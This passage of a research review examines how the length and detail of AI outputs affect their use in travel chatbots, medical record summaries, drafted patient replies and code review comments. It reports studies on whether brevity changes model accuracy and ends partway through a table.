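Detailed answers raised cognitive load by about six points for both near and far trips. They scored more than a point higher on intention for near trips, and the scores were almost identical for far trips. These results suggest that load by itself does not make people less willing, since that would have lowered intention in both cases.

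Yang and colleagues emphasise the benefit of matching the answer to the trip. Average intention was 3.39 when the two matched and 2.81 when they did not. But a developer cannot choose when a user will travel, so it is more useful to compare the two answers for the same trip. Detailed answers raised intention a great deal for trips in the near future, but overviews did not raise it for trips further off.

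For trips far in the future, detail made the answer a little more useful but clearly less easy to use, a trade-off described by the technology acceptance model, and people's intention to use the system barely changed. For trips coming up soon, people found the detailed answer both more useful and easier to use, even though it took more mental effort. A traveller who leaves next week needs the opening hours, and looking them up elsewhere would be harder than reading another 200 words.

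Photographs probably contributed much of the benefit. Averaged over near and far trips, detailed answers with photographs scored 3.66 on intention, and overviews with a map scored 2.86. Without pictures, detailed answers scored 3.08 and overviews scored 2.79, and a rough calculation indicates that this difference could be due to chance. People found the detailed text harder to use than the overview when neither had pictures (4.85 against 5.51). The evidence that people want more words is therefore weaker than it appears in the table, although detailed text without pictures did not score lower on intention than the overview without pictures.

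The travel plans offer some evidence besides ratings. When the answer did not match the trip, people used more words such as "will", "must" and "definitely" (1.33 per plan, compared with 1.06) while reporting less confidence in their decisions. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that people wanted to finish an unpleasant task quickly. The difference is small, though, and "will" is a common word in travel plans.

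The experiment probably did not overload anyone. Reading 300 words takes about 75 seconds, participants had no deadline, and average load stayed below 40 out of 100. The researchers also measured intention with a single statement that the participant would prefer travel information in this format, which is closer to a preference than to adoption.

These results are consistent with Wu and colleagues' if willingness to use a system depends on what readers get for their effort. The chatbots with long scripts made customers read apologies before they could get help, while the detailed travel answers gave people useful facts, such as when the museum opened. But the two experiments also differed in country, task and amount of text, among other things, so this explanation needs a direct test. Researchers could add the same number of words to two versions of a system's answers, using useful facts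 in one and padding in the other, and compare how many people come back to each version.

### More turns instead of longer answers

A conversation can also become longer because the chatbot asks more questions. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024) gave 24 people, mostly university students, two chatbots based on GPT-4. One answered immediately, while the other first asked three, five or seven questions about the person's situation, depending on the group. Each participant asked each chatbot three questions, which the researchers had taken from Reddit and sorted by how well they suited a conversation.

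| Average satisfaction (1–5) | No questions first | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics that suit a conversation | 3.64 | 3.44 | 3.57 | 4.33 |
| Topics that do not | 4.36 | 4.13 | 4.20 | 4.17 |

For topics that suited a conversation, people were more satisfied after seven questions than after none, but the difference was only just statistically significant and was based on 12 conversations. Satisfaction was no higher after three or five questions than after none. For other topics, such as what a newsstand is, the extra questions made little difference.

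Online workers who read the conversations afterwards also saw little difference in quality, with average helpfulness ratings between 3.89 and 4.09 out of 5. For topics that suited a conversation, they found the longest conversations more repetitive than those with three questions or none. Some participants in the conversations found the extra questions engaging, while others preferred a direct answer when they were in a hurry. In pilot sessions, ten or more questions per conversation had tired people out, but those sessions also lasted more than an hour and a half.

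The number of turns is a separate variable from output length. One 600-word answer and six 100-word messages both take two and a half minutes to read. With six messages, the reader gets 100 words at a time and can redirect the conversation between them, but also has to type replies and wait. The replies can also make the final answer more relevant. If a chatbot asks the doctor what she needs to decide, and she says she is choosing a painkiller, it can give her the kidney result and leave out the vaccinations.

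Huang and colleagues controlled how many questions the chatbot asked but did not report how long its messages were. More turns could therefore have meant either more or less reading, so the results cannot show whether people would have been happier with longer or shorter answers.

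## How length affects use at work: medical records, patient messages and code review

People who say they intend to stop using a system may keep using it, so the last step of the argument depends on records of what they actually do, which workplace software keeps. A hospital's system can log whether a doctor starts a reply to a patient from an AI draft or a blank page. Code-sharing sites record whether programmers changed their code after an AI reviewer commented.

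Most of these records show whether people relied on a particular output, rather than whether they adopted the tool. A doctor may reject today's draft and still use the tool for years. None of the studies below randomly assigned people longer or shorter outputs. Some compared output length with use, while others only recorded complaints about length.

### Summaries of medical records

A summary can contain too much even when it is short. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and family doctors summarise the same 70 invented patient records, each covering ten consultations. Both were asked to write about 100 words for a clinician about to see the patient. Three doctors rated each summary. They agreed that there was no superfluous information in 91.9 per cent of ratings of the clinicians' summaries, but in only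 40.5 per cent of ratings of the AI summaries.

Both kinds of summary had the same target length, so the complaint was probably more about the choice of facts than about length. Despite this complaint, raters more often said they could accept the AI summaries without edits, and less often found that something important was missing. Overall, the AI summaries scored slightly lower, at 7.00 out of 10 against 7.39. The researchers did not reveal who had written each summary, but the raters guessed correctly about 90 per cent of the time, so their opinions of AI could have influenced the scores.

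Physicians who tried a commercial tool also complained more about content than about length. For *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected written comments from ten physicians on 147 AI summaries of real records. The physicians were testing the tool, part of the widely used Epic records system, before their hospitals introduced it. The table shows the most common types of comment, and one summary could receive several.

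| Type of comment | Number |
|---|---|
| Positive | 71 |
| Missing information | 46 |
| Technical limits, such as too few notes included | 27 |
| Suggestions about formatting | 23 |
| Confusing information | 20 |
| Irrelevant information | 17 |
| Too long | 6 |
| False information | 5 |

Physicians complained most often about omissions, and they objected to irrelevant information nearly three times as often as to length. In the published example of a complaint about length, the physician wanted five sentences cut to two because they contained irrelevant material. Some omissions occurred because the tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only 8,192 tokens of notes and summary together. Newer models can handle far more.

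Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, studied a similar Epic tool in live use by 22 volunteer clinicians at a New York health system. The clinicians rated 444 summaries by choosing from a list of comments. They called 60.6 per cent useful and accurate, 19.3 per cent too short or lacking important information, and 18.0 per cent too long or partly irrelevant. Because the last option combined length with relevance, the ratings don't show how many summaries were simply too long. But complaints of too little and too much were almost equally common, so shortening every summary would probably have pleased some clinicians and annoyed about as many others.

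These clinicians spent an average of 3 minutes 4 seconds per visit reviewing a record, down from 3 minutes 22 seconds, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 32 per cent said the tool made them more efficient, but 64 per cent said they would prefer to work at a practice that offered it.

Physicians in a laboratory test were also willing to use AI summaries that had shown no clear benefit. Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, asked eight physicians to answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure. For some patients, the physicians had an AI summary as well as the full record. They took 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without it, which was not a significant difference (*p* = 0.46), and their accuracy was about the same. All eight still said they were likely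 or very likely to use such summaries in practice.

When the physicians had a summary, they answered 69.5 per cent of the questions from it alone. They rated 89.7 per cent of the summaries as comprehensive but only 65.5 per cent as relevant, so some surplus information did not stop them from using or wanting the tool. With only eight physicians, the study could easily have missed a saving of a minute. It also recorded whether they intended to use the tool but not whether they later did.

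### Drafted replies to patients

Many hospitals let patients write to their doctors through a website, and since 2023 some have used AI to draft the replies. The clinician sees the draft beside the patient's message and clicks to start either from the draft or from a blank reply. Researchers can use these clicks to measure directly how often clinicians rely on the drafts.

Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in 2023. On average, each clinician used 20 per cent of the available drafts. Those who answered many messages tended to use a smaller share, so the clinicians together used about 14 per cent. They spent no less time on messages than before, although the 73 who completed surveys before and after reported less mental load and exhaustion.

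The surveys also allow a comparison of willingness with use. Clinicians rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to recommend the tool. The net promoter score is the percentage who answered 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answered 6 or less.

| Group | Net promoter score | Average share of drafts used |
|---|---|---|
| Primary care pharmacists | 71 | 44% |
| Gastroenterology nurses | 50 | 29% |
| Primary care physicians and advanced practitioners | 13 | 15% |
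| Gastroenterology physicians and advanced practitioners | −19 | 24% |
| Primary care nurses | −60 | 11% |

Groups that liked the tool more generally used it more, as expected from the fourth step of the argument. If opinion and use were unrelated, the rankings would match this closely only about 4 per cent of the time. However, some groups had fewer than ten members, and clinicians may have formed their opinion after finding the drafts useful or useless. The comparison also does not show how length affects use, because the same system wrote the drafts for every group.

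In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024) randomly gave 52 physician volunteers access to drafts either immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with 70 colleagues who had no access. Drafts increased the time physicians spent reading before they replied by 21.8 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 5.2 to 41.0) and made replies 17.9 per cent longer (10.1 to 26.2). Writing time did not change significantly.

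In the group that started first, the median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds. One of the published drafts is 103 words long and would take about 26 seconds to read. Physicians therefore probably skimmed or skipped many drafts, although some messages had no draft.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies that 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital sent in 2024. The clinicians started from the AI draft in 58 per cent of cases, but in more than half of those, less than 10 per cent of the wording matched the draft on one measure. If those replies are not counted as uses of the draft, the rate of use falls to 25 per cent. Overlap in the same replies was much higher on a second measure, so the true rate is uncertain.

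The table gives medians, so the times do not add up exactly. "Kept" means a match of at least 10 per cent on the first measure.

| What the clinician did | Words in draft | Seconds before starting reply | Seconds writing | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank reply | 49 | 34 | 88 | 157 |
| Started from the draft, kept little | 50 | 54 | 100 | 171 |
| Kept a short draft | 34 | 56 | 43 | 117 |
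| Kept a medium draft | 53 | 53 | 74 | 144 |
| Kept a long draft | 100 | 55 | 145 | 198 |

Clinicians who kept a draft reply waited about 55 seconds before starting to edit it, whether it had 34 words or 100. Once they started, they spent more than three times as long on the long drafts as on the short ones. The long drafts may have answered harder messages, so length may not explain all of the difference.

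Drafts sped up the writing itself. Dividing the medians gives roughly 1.4 seconds per word for replies based on a draft and 2.6 for replies written from scratch. But the replies based on drafts were longer, with a median of 54 words instead of 34, and the total time was almost the same (153 seconds against 157). Clinicians seem to have used the time they saved on each word to send longer replies.

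It is unclear whether patients benefit from longer replies. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which members of the public were more satisfied with longer replies when clinicians wrote them, but not when AI did.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the newest overview, suggests that these hospitals were typical. It covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients, published up to September 2025. Reported use in live deployments was low, ranging from 12 to 36 per cent, and clinicians edited nearly every draft before sending it. Drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies and did not consistently save time.

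### Why clinicians leave drafts unused

In the Dutch hospital, the drafts clinicians ignored were slightly shorter than the ones they used, with a median of 49 words against 53. This suggests that length didn't put them off. But complicated messages could be hiding an effect, because they may both lead to longer drafts and make clinicians more eager for help.

The differences between departments were much larger. Neurologists started from the draft in 95 per cent of replies and oncologists in 21 per cent, although the hospital gave the AI the same instructions for both. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues suggest that the departments differ in the kinds of message they receive, how they work, and what they need from a reply.

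At Stanford, Garcia and colleagues sorted the clinicians' written comments by theme. The table shows the themes about possible problems with the drafts or with how they fit into the clinicians' work.

| Theme | Negative comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 14 | 26 |
| Relevance | 9 | 18 |
| Workflow | 9 | 16 |
| Length | 8 | 11 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 9 |
| Completeness | 4 | 5 |

Most comments about length were negative, but these made up only 8 of the 57 negative comments. The only positive comment on length came from a clinician who would have answered a refill request with one short sentence and was pleased that the draft was almost a whole letter. Another clinician called the drafts needlessly wordy, so no single length would have suited both.

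Tone matters more for drafts than for summaries because the clinician has to sign the text. Tone is also easy to confuse with length. A physician in the study by Tai-Seale and colleagues called the drafts "too nice and wordy", and cutting the pleasantries would have fixed both faults.

Two of their published examples show that a physician can change a draft's medical content with or without shortening it. In one, the physician replaced a 103-word draft with a 59-word reply, keeping only the first sentence. The draft had suggested that the patient might need an X-ray, but the physician wanted to examine the patient first. In the other, the physician turned a 160-word draft into a 173-word reply, keeping the pleasantries and adding a concern about the dose of a drug.

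Errors and workflow also add work for clinicians, who have to read a draft to find out whether it is any good. One at Stanford complained of having to do this before starting on the patient's actual request. Shorter drafts make this check faster but do not remove it. Better drafts may not be enough to increase use. In one deployment described by Hu and colleagues, new instructions for the AI reduced the number of negative ratings, but clinicians used the drafts no more often. In a later follow-up that also included nurses, use there rose from 17.5 to 35.8 per cent.

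These deployments used GPT-4, a model from 2023. Newer models may make fewer mistakes and imitate a clinician's tone better, but the clinician still has a second text to read.

### AI comments on computer code

Before programmers add a change to shared software, a colleague usually reads it and comments on possible problems. AI tools now do this too. Some of their comments include replacement code that the programmer can accept with a click, and the project's history records whether anyone changed the code afterwards.

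Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, collected more than 22,000 comments by AI review tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. They compared 4,486 of these, from four tools, with 1,166 comments by people. Sixty per cent of the human comments led to changes, while the rate for the AI tools ranged from 0.9 to 19.2 per cent.

The researchers concluded that concise comments were more likely to lead to changes, but the evidence for this is weak. They trained a model on 3,879 comments that contained a specific suggestion, to predict from 36 features whether a comment would lead to a change. They then calculated how much each feature raised or lowered each prediction. The correlation between a comment's length and the effect of length on the prediction was −0.24, although the researchers had said they would focus on correlations stronger than 0.3. The corresponding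 correlation for the share of code in a comment was 0.89.

These correlations measure the direction and consistency of an effect, not its size. Length still ranked seventh of the 36 features in importance, so the model did use it. A feature can be important but weakly correlated if its effect changes direction, for example if very short and very long comments both do badly.

When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the 2,990 AI comments, length was no longer among the ten most important features, possibly because length in the full set partly indicated whether a person had written the comment. The share of code in a comment remained important. AI comments that were more than about half code led to changes 23.2 per cent of the time, compared with 4.2 per cent for those with no code.

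The comments were often vague. About 40 per cent of those from the most widely used tool contained no specific suggestion, and the tools' comments often included a note that more detail would require further context. The number of comments may also matter. The same tool's suggestions led to changes 12.8 per cent of the time when programmers set it to run only under certain conditions, and 6.8 per cent when it commented on every change.

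A larger study found a similarly small link between a comment's length and its usefulness. In *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) analysed 54,713 comments by three newer AI agents (Copilot, Cursor and Codex). They counted a comment as useful if a person marked it as resolved or said that they had fixed the problem. The median length was 356 characters for useful comments and 405 for the others. The difference was statistically significant because the sample was so large, but the researchers call its size negligible.

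They also estimated the effect of length while accounting for other features, including whether the comment contained replacement code:

log(*odds of being useful*) = *b*₀ − 0.077 × log(*length*) + 0.481 × *code suggestion* + *other features*

If the logarithms are natural, doubling a comment's length multiplies its odds of being useful by 2^−0.077, or about 0.95. About 71 per cent of all comments were useful, so doubling the length of a typical comment would lower its chance of being useful by roughly one percentage point. Including replacement code multiplies the odds by 1.62, which would raise that chance from 71 to about 80 per cent.

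Length had a stronger effect on comments about faults in how the software works, where doubling the length lowered the odds by about 10%. It had no significant effect on comments about style, structure and documentation. But the model also included an AI judge's rating of conciseness, which may have accounted for part of the effect of length.

Usefulness rose slightly and then fell as comments gave more kinds of reason. Comments that gave one kind, such as a rule or an example, were useful 68.7 per cent of the time, compared with 71.7 per cent for two kinds and 65.0 per cent for four or more. The last group had only 397 comments, which may have dealt with harder problems.

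*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations and found that programmers adopted 16.6 per cent of AI agents' code suggestions and 56.5 per cent of people's. The AI comments were also harder to read, scoring about 43 on the Flesch scale against 67 to 73 for people's. The study's measures of comment quality did not include length, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the other two studies. It also cannot show whether difficult wording lowered adoption, because people's suggestions differed from the agents' in many other ways.

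These studies counted different things, so their rates are not directly comparable. Cynthia and colleagues found that people resolved 72.9 per cent of Copilot's comments, but marking a comment as resolved takes one click, and some programmers may have done it just to clear the page. Zhong and colleagues counted a suggestion as adopted only if the code moved closer to it and the change remained in the finished version.

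Programmers who explained why they had not resolved an AI comment rarely objected to its form. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 such discussions and found that the programmer had accepted the advice in 114 of them. In the rest, the most common reasons were that the programmer had written the code that way on purpose (112) and that the AI was wrong (67). Others disputed the comment, put off the change or wanted to discuss it further. Eleven dismissed the comment as having little value, and the study had no category for length. Similarly, Sun and colleagues examined 50 replies to AI comments that had led to no change and found that 64 per cent defended the existing code.

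But programmers had replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments in the larger study, or about 7 per cent. Those who disagreed with a comment had more reason to reply than those who skipped it because it was long, so the stated reasons probably understate the role of length.

### Is length the cause?

The ten studies treated length differently, and only some recorded behaviour.

| Study | What it did with length | What people did |
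|---|---|---|
| Shemtob and colleagues | Set the same target for both kinds of summary | Not recorded |
| Kahl and colleagues | Counted complaints | Not recorded |
| Silberlust and colleagues | Counted complaints, combined with irrelevance | Time spent on records |
| Verma and colleagues | Noted comments | Time, accuracy and use of the summary |
| Garcia and colleagues | Counted comments | Drafts used |
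| Tai-Seale and colleagues | Measured the length of replies | Time spent on messages |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Measured the length of drafts and replies | Drafts used, and time |
| Sun and colleagues | Measured the length of comments | Code changed |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Measured the length of comments | Comments resolved |
| Zhong and colleagues | Measured reading ease instead | Suggestions adopted |

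Only the Dutch study of drafts and the two studies of code comments by Sun and Cynthia compared the length of outputs with their use. The Dutch study found no sign that clinicians avoided longer drafts, and the other two found weak links between length and use. The studies of summaries recorded little about what users did, partly because one tool displayed its summary whenever a clinician opened a record, so the display was not evidence that anyone had chosen to read it.

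Users also need different things in the three fields. A doctor reading a summary wants it to be complete, because she can skip an unneeded fact more easily than find a missing one. A reply to a patient has to sound like the person who signs it. A programmer wants a correct change that is ready to use, and can ignore a comment with almost no effort. Length is a small part of what users complain about in each field, but it could matter more to a doctor who has five minutes than to a programmer who can return to a comment tomorrow.

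Even if people used long outputs less often, that would not prove length was the reason, because vague outputs are often long. Suppose programmers act on 30 per cent of an AI tool's specific comments and 10 per cent of its vague ones, regardless of length. If the long comments are more often vague, programmers will act on a smaller share of them than of the short ones, even though length itself has no effect.

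| | Short comments | Long comments |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | 400, of which 120 lead to changes | 100, of which 30 lead to changes |
| Vague | 200, of which 20 lead to changes | 300, of which 30 lead to changes |
| Share that lead to changes | 23% | 15% |

Short comments appear to work much better even though length has no effect, so a developer who shortened the vague comments would gain nothing. A developer could also make the opposite mistake, because useful outputs sometimes need more words, and their usefulness can make the effort of reading them harder to notice.

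### An experiment that could tell

A hospital could separate these causes by randomly assigning one of four versions of each drafted reply. Suppose a patient asks whether he may take ibuprofen for his knee:

| Version | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 50 | Tells him not to, gives the reason and offers an alternative |
| Padded | 100 | The same facts and tone in more words |
| Partly irrelevant | 100 | The short version plus facts about his wrist and vaccinations |
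| Vague | 50 | General advice about painkillers and an offer of an appointment |

If length itself puts clinicians off, they should use the padded version less than the short one. If irrelevant content puts them off, they should use the partly irrelevant version less than the padded one, which is equally long. The short and vague versions are also the same length, so a preference for the short one would show the effect of vagueness. Doctors would first have to check that all four versions were accurate, so that errors could not explain the result.

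If clinicians used 20 per cent of the short drafts, the hospital would need about 2,600 replies for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 17 per cent with the other version. It would need more in practice, because replies by the same clinician tend to be similar. The Stanford pilot produced 9,621 replies for which a draft was available in five weeks, so a few months at a hospital of that size might be enough.

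That experiment would measure reliance. To measure adoption, the hospital would have to give each clinician only one version for several months, because someone who saw all four would form one opinion of the whole tool. It could ask clinicians after one month whether they planned to keep using the drafts, then check after six months how many still opened them. Programmers could do the same with code review comments by comparing short and padded versions of the same suggestion, with the same replacement code.

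## How much detail is enough

How much detail an answer needs depends on what the reader has to do with it. A 50-word reply might tell a patient not to take ibuprofen, give the reason and offer an alternative. That may be enough if he only wants to know whether to take the tablet, but he may need more to check that the advice fits his case. Even if the reply seems complete, he could follow it exactly and still come to harm because of something it left out.

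### Three minimum lengths

Each of these needs has its own minimum length. The table gives a short warning for each, addressed to the 71-year-old with knee pain, who takes the blood thinner apixaban.

| Purpose | Warning | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | No, don't take ibuprofen for your knee. | 7 |
| Let him check the answer | No, don't take ibuprofen. You take apixaban, and together they can cause serious bleeding. Your latest kidney result (eGFR 44, down from 71) adds to the risk. | 27 |
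| Prevent a harmful misreading | No, don't take ibuprofen or similar painkillers such as naproxen. Keep taking your apixaban, because stopping it could cause a stroke. | 21 |

The seven-word answer is correct, but it gives him nothing to check. If his cardiologist took him off apixaban last month and his record still lists it, only the 27-word warning would help him notice the error. But a patient who learns from that warning that the combination causes bleeding may skip the apixaban and take the ibuprofen, the mistake that the 21-word warning guards against.

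The safest warning therefore differs from the others in its facts as well as its length, and it is shorter than the one he can check. A warning that served all three purposes would need about 44 words, or 11 seconds of reading. His doctor would need fewer words because she already knows about naproxen and strokes.

AI systems do omit this kind of information. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT in delivering patient instructions for medications*, experts judged nearly all of ChatGPT's instructions incomplete. The omissions for apixaban included drug interactions, warnings and advice on missed doses.

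### Two early studies of explanations

Two studies from before the chatbot era are often cited on opposite sides of this question. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) tested 17 people with a music recommender that chose up to eight songs for each of them. Participants received explanations on paper that varied in soundness (how truthfully each part described the system) and completeness (how much of the system they described). After each song, a researcher asked the participant why the system had chosen it. The researchers scored understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10.

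| Soundness | Completeness | Understanding | Trust in the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Three of the four best scores | Mostly the highest |
| Medium | Medium | Mostly among the lowest scores | In between |
| High | Low | Among the worst | In between |
| Low | High | Second-highest average | The three lowest ratings |

The fullest explanation did best, although even the top score was only 8.4. The researchers had expected it to overload people and the medium one to be the best compromise. People found truthful detail confusing without the wider picture. Those who saw the most truthful explanations expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others (an average of 7.0 times each, compared with 3.3).

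With four or five people per version, one unusually attentive person could change a group's result. The scoring also favoured complete explanations, because participants earned points for describing how the system worked and only complete explanations included an overview of this. Participants also had plenty of time, with sessions of up to two hours in which a researcher asked them questions. The study is good evidence that ordinary people can use a full explanation when they have a reason to study it, but it provides little evidence about how a doctor with five minutes would use one.

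Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, tested explanations on 103 students in an online course who had graded one another's essays. An algorithm adjusted the grades to allow for harsh, lenient or careless graders. Students were randomly assigned to see only their final grade, the grade with an explanation of the adjustment, or the grade with both the explanation and their peers' original grades. They then rated their trust in the process on a scale from 0 to 6.

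| What students saw | Trust when the grade was about as expected | Trust when it was lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Grade and explanation | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Grade, explanation and original grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Disappointed students trusted the process less than others did, except when they saw the middle version, which gave the explanation without the original grades. Averaged over all students, the amount of information made no significant difference. Kizilcec did not report how the three versions compared directly among disappointed students. If disappointed students made up half of each group, a rough calculation suggests that a gap like the one between the middle and fullest versions would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time, and a gap like the one between the middle and briefest versions about 8 per cent of the time.

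The amount of information probably did not cause the loss of trust, since the explanation had 57 words and the fullest version added only a few grades and adjustments. Kizilcec suggests that these additions confused students, who rated their own understanding lower, or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. A student who sees that three classmates graded her essay higher than the algorithm did has a specific reason to complain.

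Both studies can be right, because they measured different things. Kulesza and colleagues mainly tested what people understood, while Kizilcec asked how much people trusted a process that had just judged their work. Their trust ratings also differed, since the music listeners rated whether the explanations were accurate and complete, not whether the system had treated them fairly. Extra detail can teach people how a system works and also give them grounds to object to it, and the resulting drop in trust is a benefit if the objection is justified.

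### What the reader already knows

A patient's daughter needs to read that apixaban is a blood thinner, but the patient's doctor does not. In education research, the expertise-reversal effect occurs when the better of two teaching methods changes as learners gain knowledge. Help that benefits beginners then stops helping advanced learners or holds them back. *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples for Learners* gives the usual reason for this effect.

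 The 2026 paper points out that experts who receive a beginner's guidance must still process what they already know, which wastes working memory.

Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* describes a meta-analysis of the expertise reversal effect by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, which covers 60 studies and 176 separate estimates. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that "expertise" here means knowledge of a specific task, not professional standing. A surgeon may be a novice about kidney doses, so an AI system cannot choose the right amount of detail from a job title alone.

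Extra explanation does not always bother experts. Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026), in *I don't know anything about laptops!*, had 251 people shop for a laptop with a scripted chatbot. The shortest version of its advice on memory was "Regarding RAM, consider 8–16 GB." Other versions added a category ("entry-level to mid-range"), a sentence on what RAM does, or both. Novices found the versions with explanations more helpful and felt they had learned more. Adding only a category did not improve these ratings. Experts' ratings did not differ significantly between versions.

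The longest advice on RAM has 28 words and the shortest has 5, so the longest takes an expert about six seconds longer to read. That difference is too small to show that experts would tolerate an extra page. The study also measured how people felt about the advice, not whether they chose a better laptop. Its results support adding a short explanation when the writer doesn't know who the reader will be.

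Explanations given during a fast task may hinder experts more. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), 38 people, most of them experienced with video games, played a game with an AI partner. Those who received no explanations scored 125 on average, and those who received them scored 114. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.136), but the scores give no sign that the explanations helped.

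### The task, the stakes and the time available

The right length also depends on the question. In *Improving Search Results Quality by Customizing Summary Lengths*, Kaisser, Hearst and Lowe (2008) found that people could predict from a search query how long its summary should be, and that summary length affected how good the results seemed. Someone who asks when a pharmacy closes wants a time, while someone who asks how apixaban works wants at least a paragraph. No fixed length could suit both, including the medium length that did best in Friedman and colleagues' experiment.

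People want different amounts of detail even from the same tool. For *From Overwhelmed to Overview*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) released an Android app that used GPT-3.5 to summarise phone notifications, then interviewed 20 people who had used it for at least a week. The interviewees wanted three levels of detail, depending on how well they could guess a message's content and how important it was likely to be. The last column applies these levels to the drug warning.

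| Level | When people wanted it | Drug warning |
|---|---|---|
| That a message exists | It was routine and they could guess the content | One new medication alert |
| What it is about | They needed to decide whether to open it | Alert about ibuprofen and apixaban |
| What it concludes | It probably mattered and the main point was short | Don't take ibuprofen with apixaban |

Even a short summary can waste a reader's time if it gives the wrong level of detail. One interviewee received a summary that mentioned the city's "feels-like temperature" but left out the number. Another said that if a summary reduced a school's email to "Typhoon Precaution Notice", he would still have to open it.

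Of the app's 79 users, 57 stopped using it within three days, and the median user received only two summaries. The interviewees mainly blamed summaries that contained too little information or did not save them enough effort, so short outputs can put people off too. But the app had other problems, such as delays, and many of the summaries that early leavers requested covered five or fewer notifications, which hardly needed summarising. The study had no comparison app, so it is unclear how many users would have left anyway.

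Readers usually need more detail when the stakes are high and less when time is short, but these conditions often occur together. *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical intern who reads brief AI summaries of overnight events just before morning rounds. The summaries help her recall the main points quickly, but she might miss a short drop in a patient's oxygen level or a small medication change. Leaving out routine facts would give her time for these events, but shortening every patient's summary by the same proportion might remove them.

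### What short summaries leave out

Qualifications are easy to cut because a sentence still makes sense without them. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. One paper had found that a weekly injection of dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for these patients. That description omits the doses, the period and the comparison, and turns one trial's result into a general claim about safety.

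Summaries by three of the newer models (ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3) made broader claims than the originals in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how broad their claims were. On average, telling models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim compared with simply asking for a summary.

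Some of these broad claims would mislead few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a change from past to present tense as a broad claim, such as from "did not result in" to "does not significantly increase", even when the summary was otherwise faithful. They also did not vary the length of the summaries, so the study cannot show that brevity caused the problem, and it contains some evidence against that explanation. Expert-written summaries of 100 medical articles were not significantly more likely to contain broad claims than the articles themselves, so a summary can evidently be short and still keep the limits of a finding. The odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of the same articles as in the experts' summaries.

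Expert readers may value text that looks unnecessary. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists praised summaries that went beyond basic warnings about when not to use a treatment, or that said it was too early to draw a firm conclusion. *ConCISE* (2025), which proposes an automatic measure of conciseness, acknowledges that legal disclosures in finance can similarly appear redundant but still be essential.

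Omissions were the most common complaint about the chart summaries that Kahl and colleagues studied, and physicians could only report the omissions they noticed. *CARE* (2026) describes a preliminary study of 75 reviews in which clinicians checking medical summaries found 50.4 per cent of the omissions unaided. When software marked possible omissions, clinicians found 60.3 per cent themselves, and clinicians and software together found 79.0 per cent. Doctors would probably notice fewer omissions when reading a summary to choose a drug than when checking it.

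### Whether brevity makes models less accurate

Asking for a short answer can also make it less accurate. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questions based partly on satire and misinformation, with either neutral instructions or instructions to be brief. The instructions to be brief made 11 of the models significantly less resistant to false information, by up to 20 per cent. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. The story was satire, so a good answer has to explain that there was no such plan, but a model trying to be brief may just name a country.

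Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, reports the opposite effect. On 115 of 1,485 problems, selected because small models had done better on them than large ones, limits on length (such as 50 words for a maths problem) raised the accuracy of large models by 26 percentage points. Almost any change of prompt might help on problems where models have been failing. If brevity made no difference to the other problems, the gain over the whole set would be about two points. On reading comprehension, the limits left large models slightly further behind small ones.

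Moderate and extreme brevity can have different effects. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) trained a small model to answer medical questions with a penalty for length, then tested it on 1,000 multiple-choice questions:

| Strength of penalty | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 40.8% |
| 0.25 | 44.0% |
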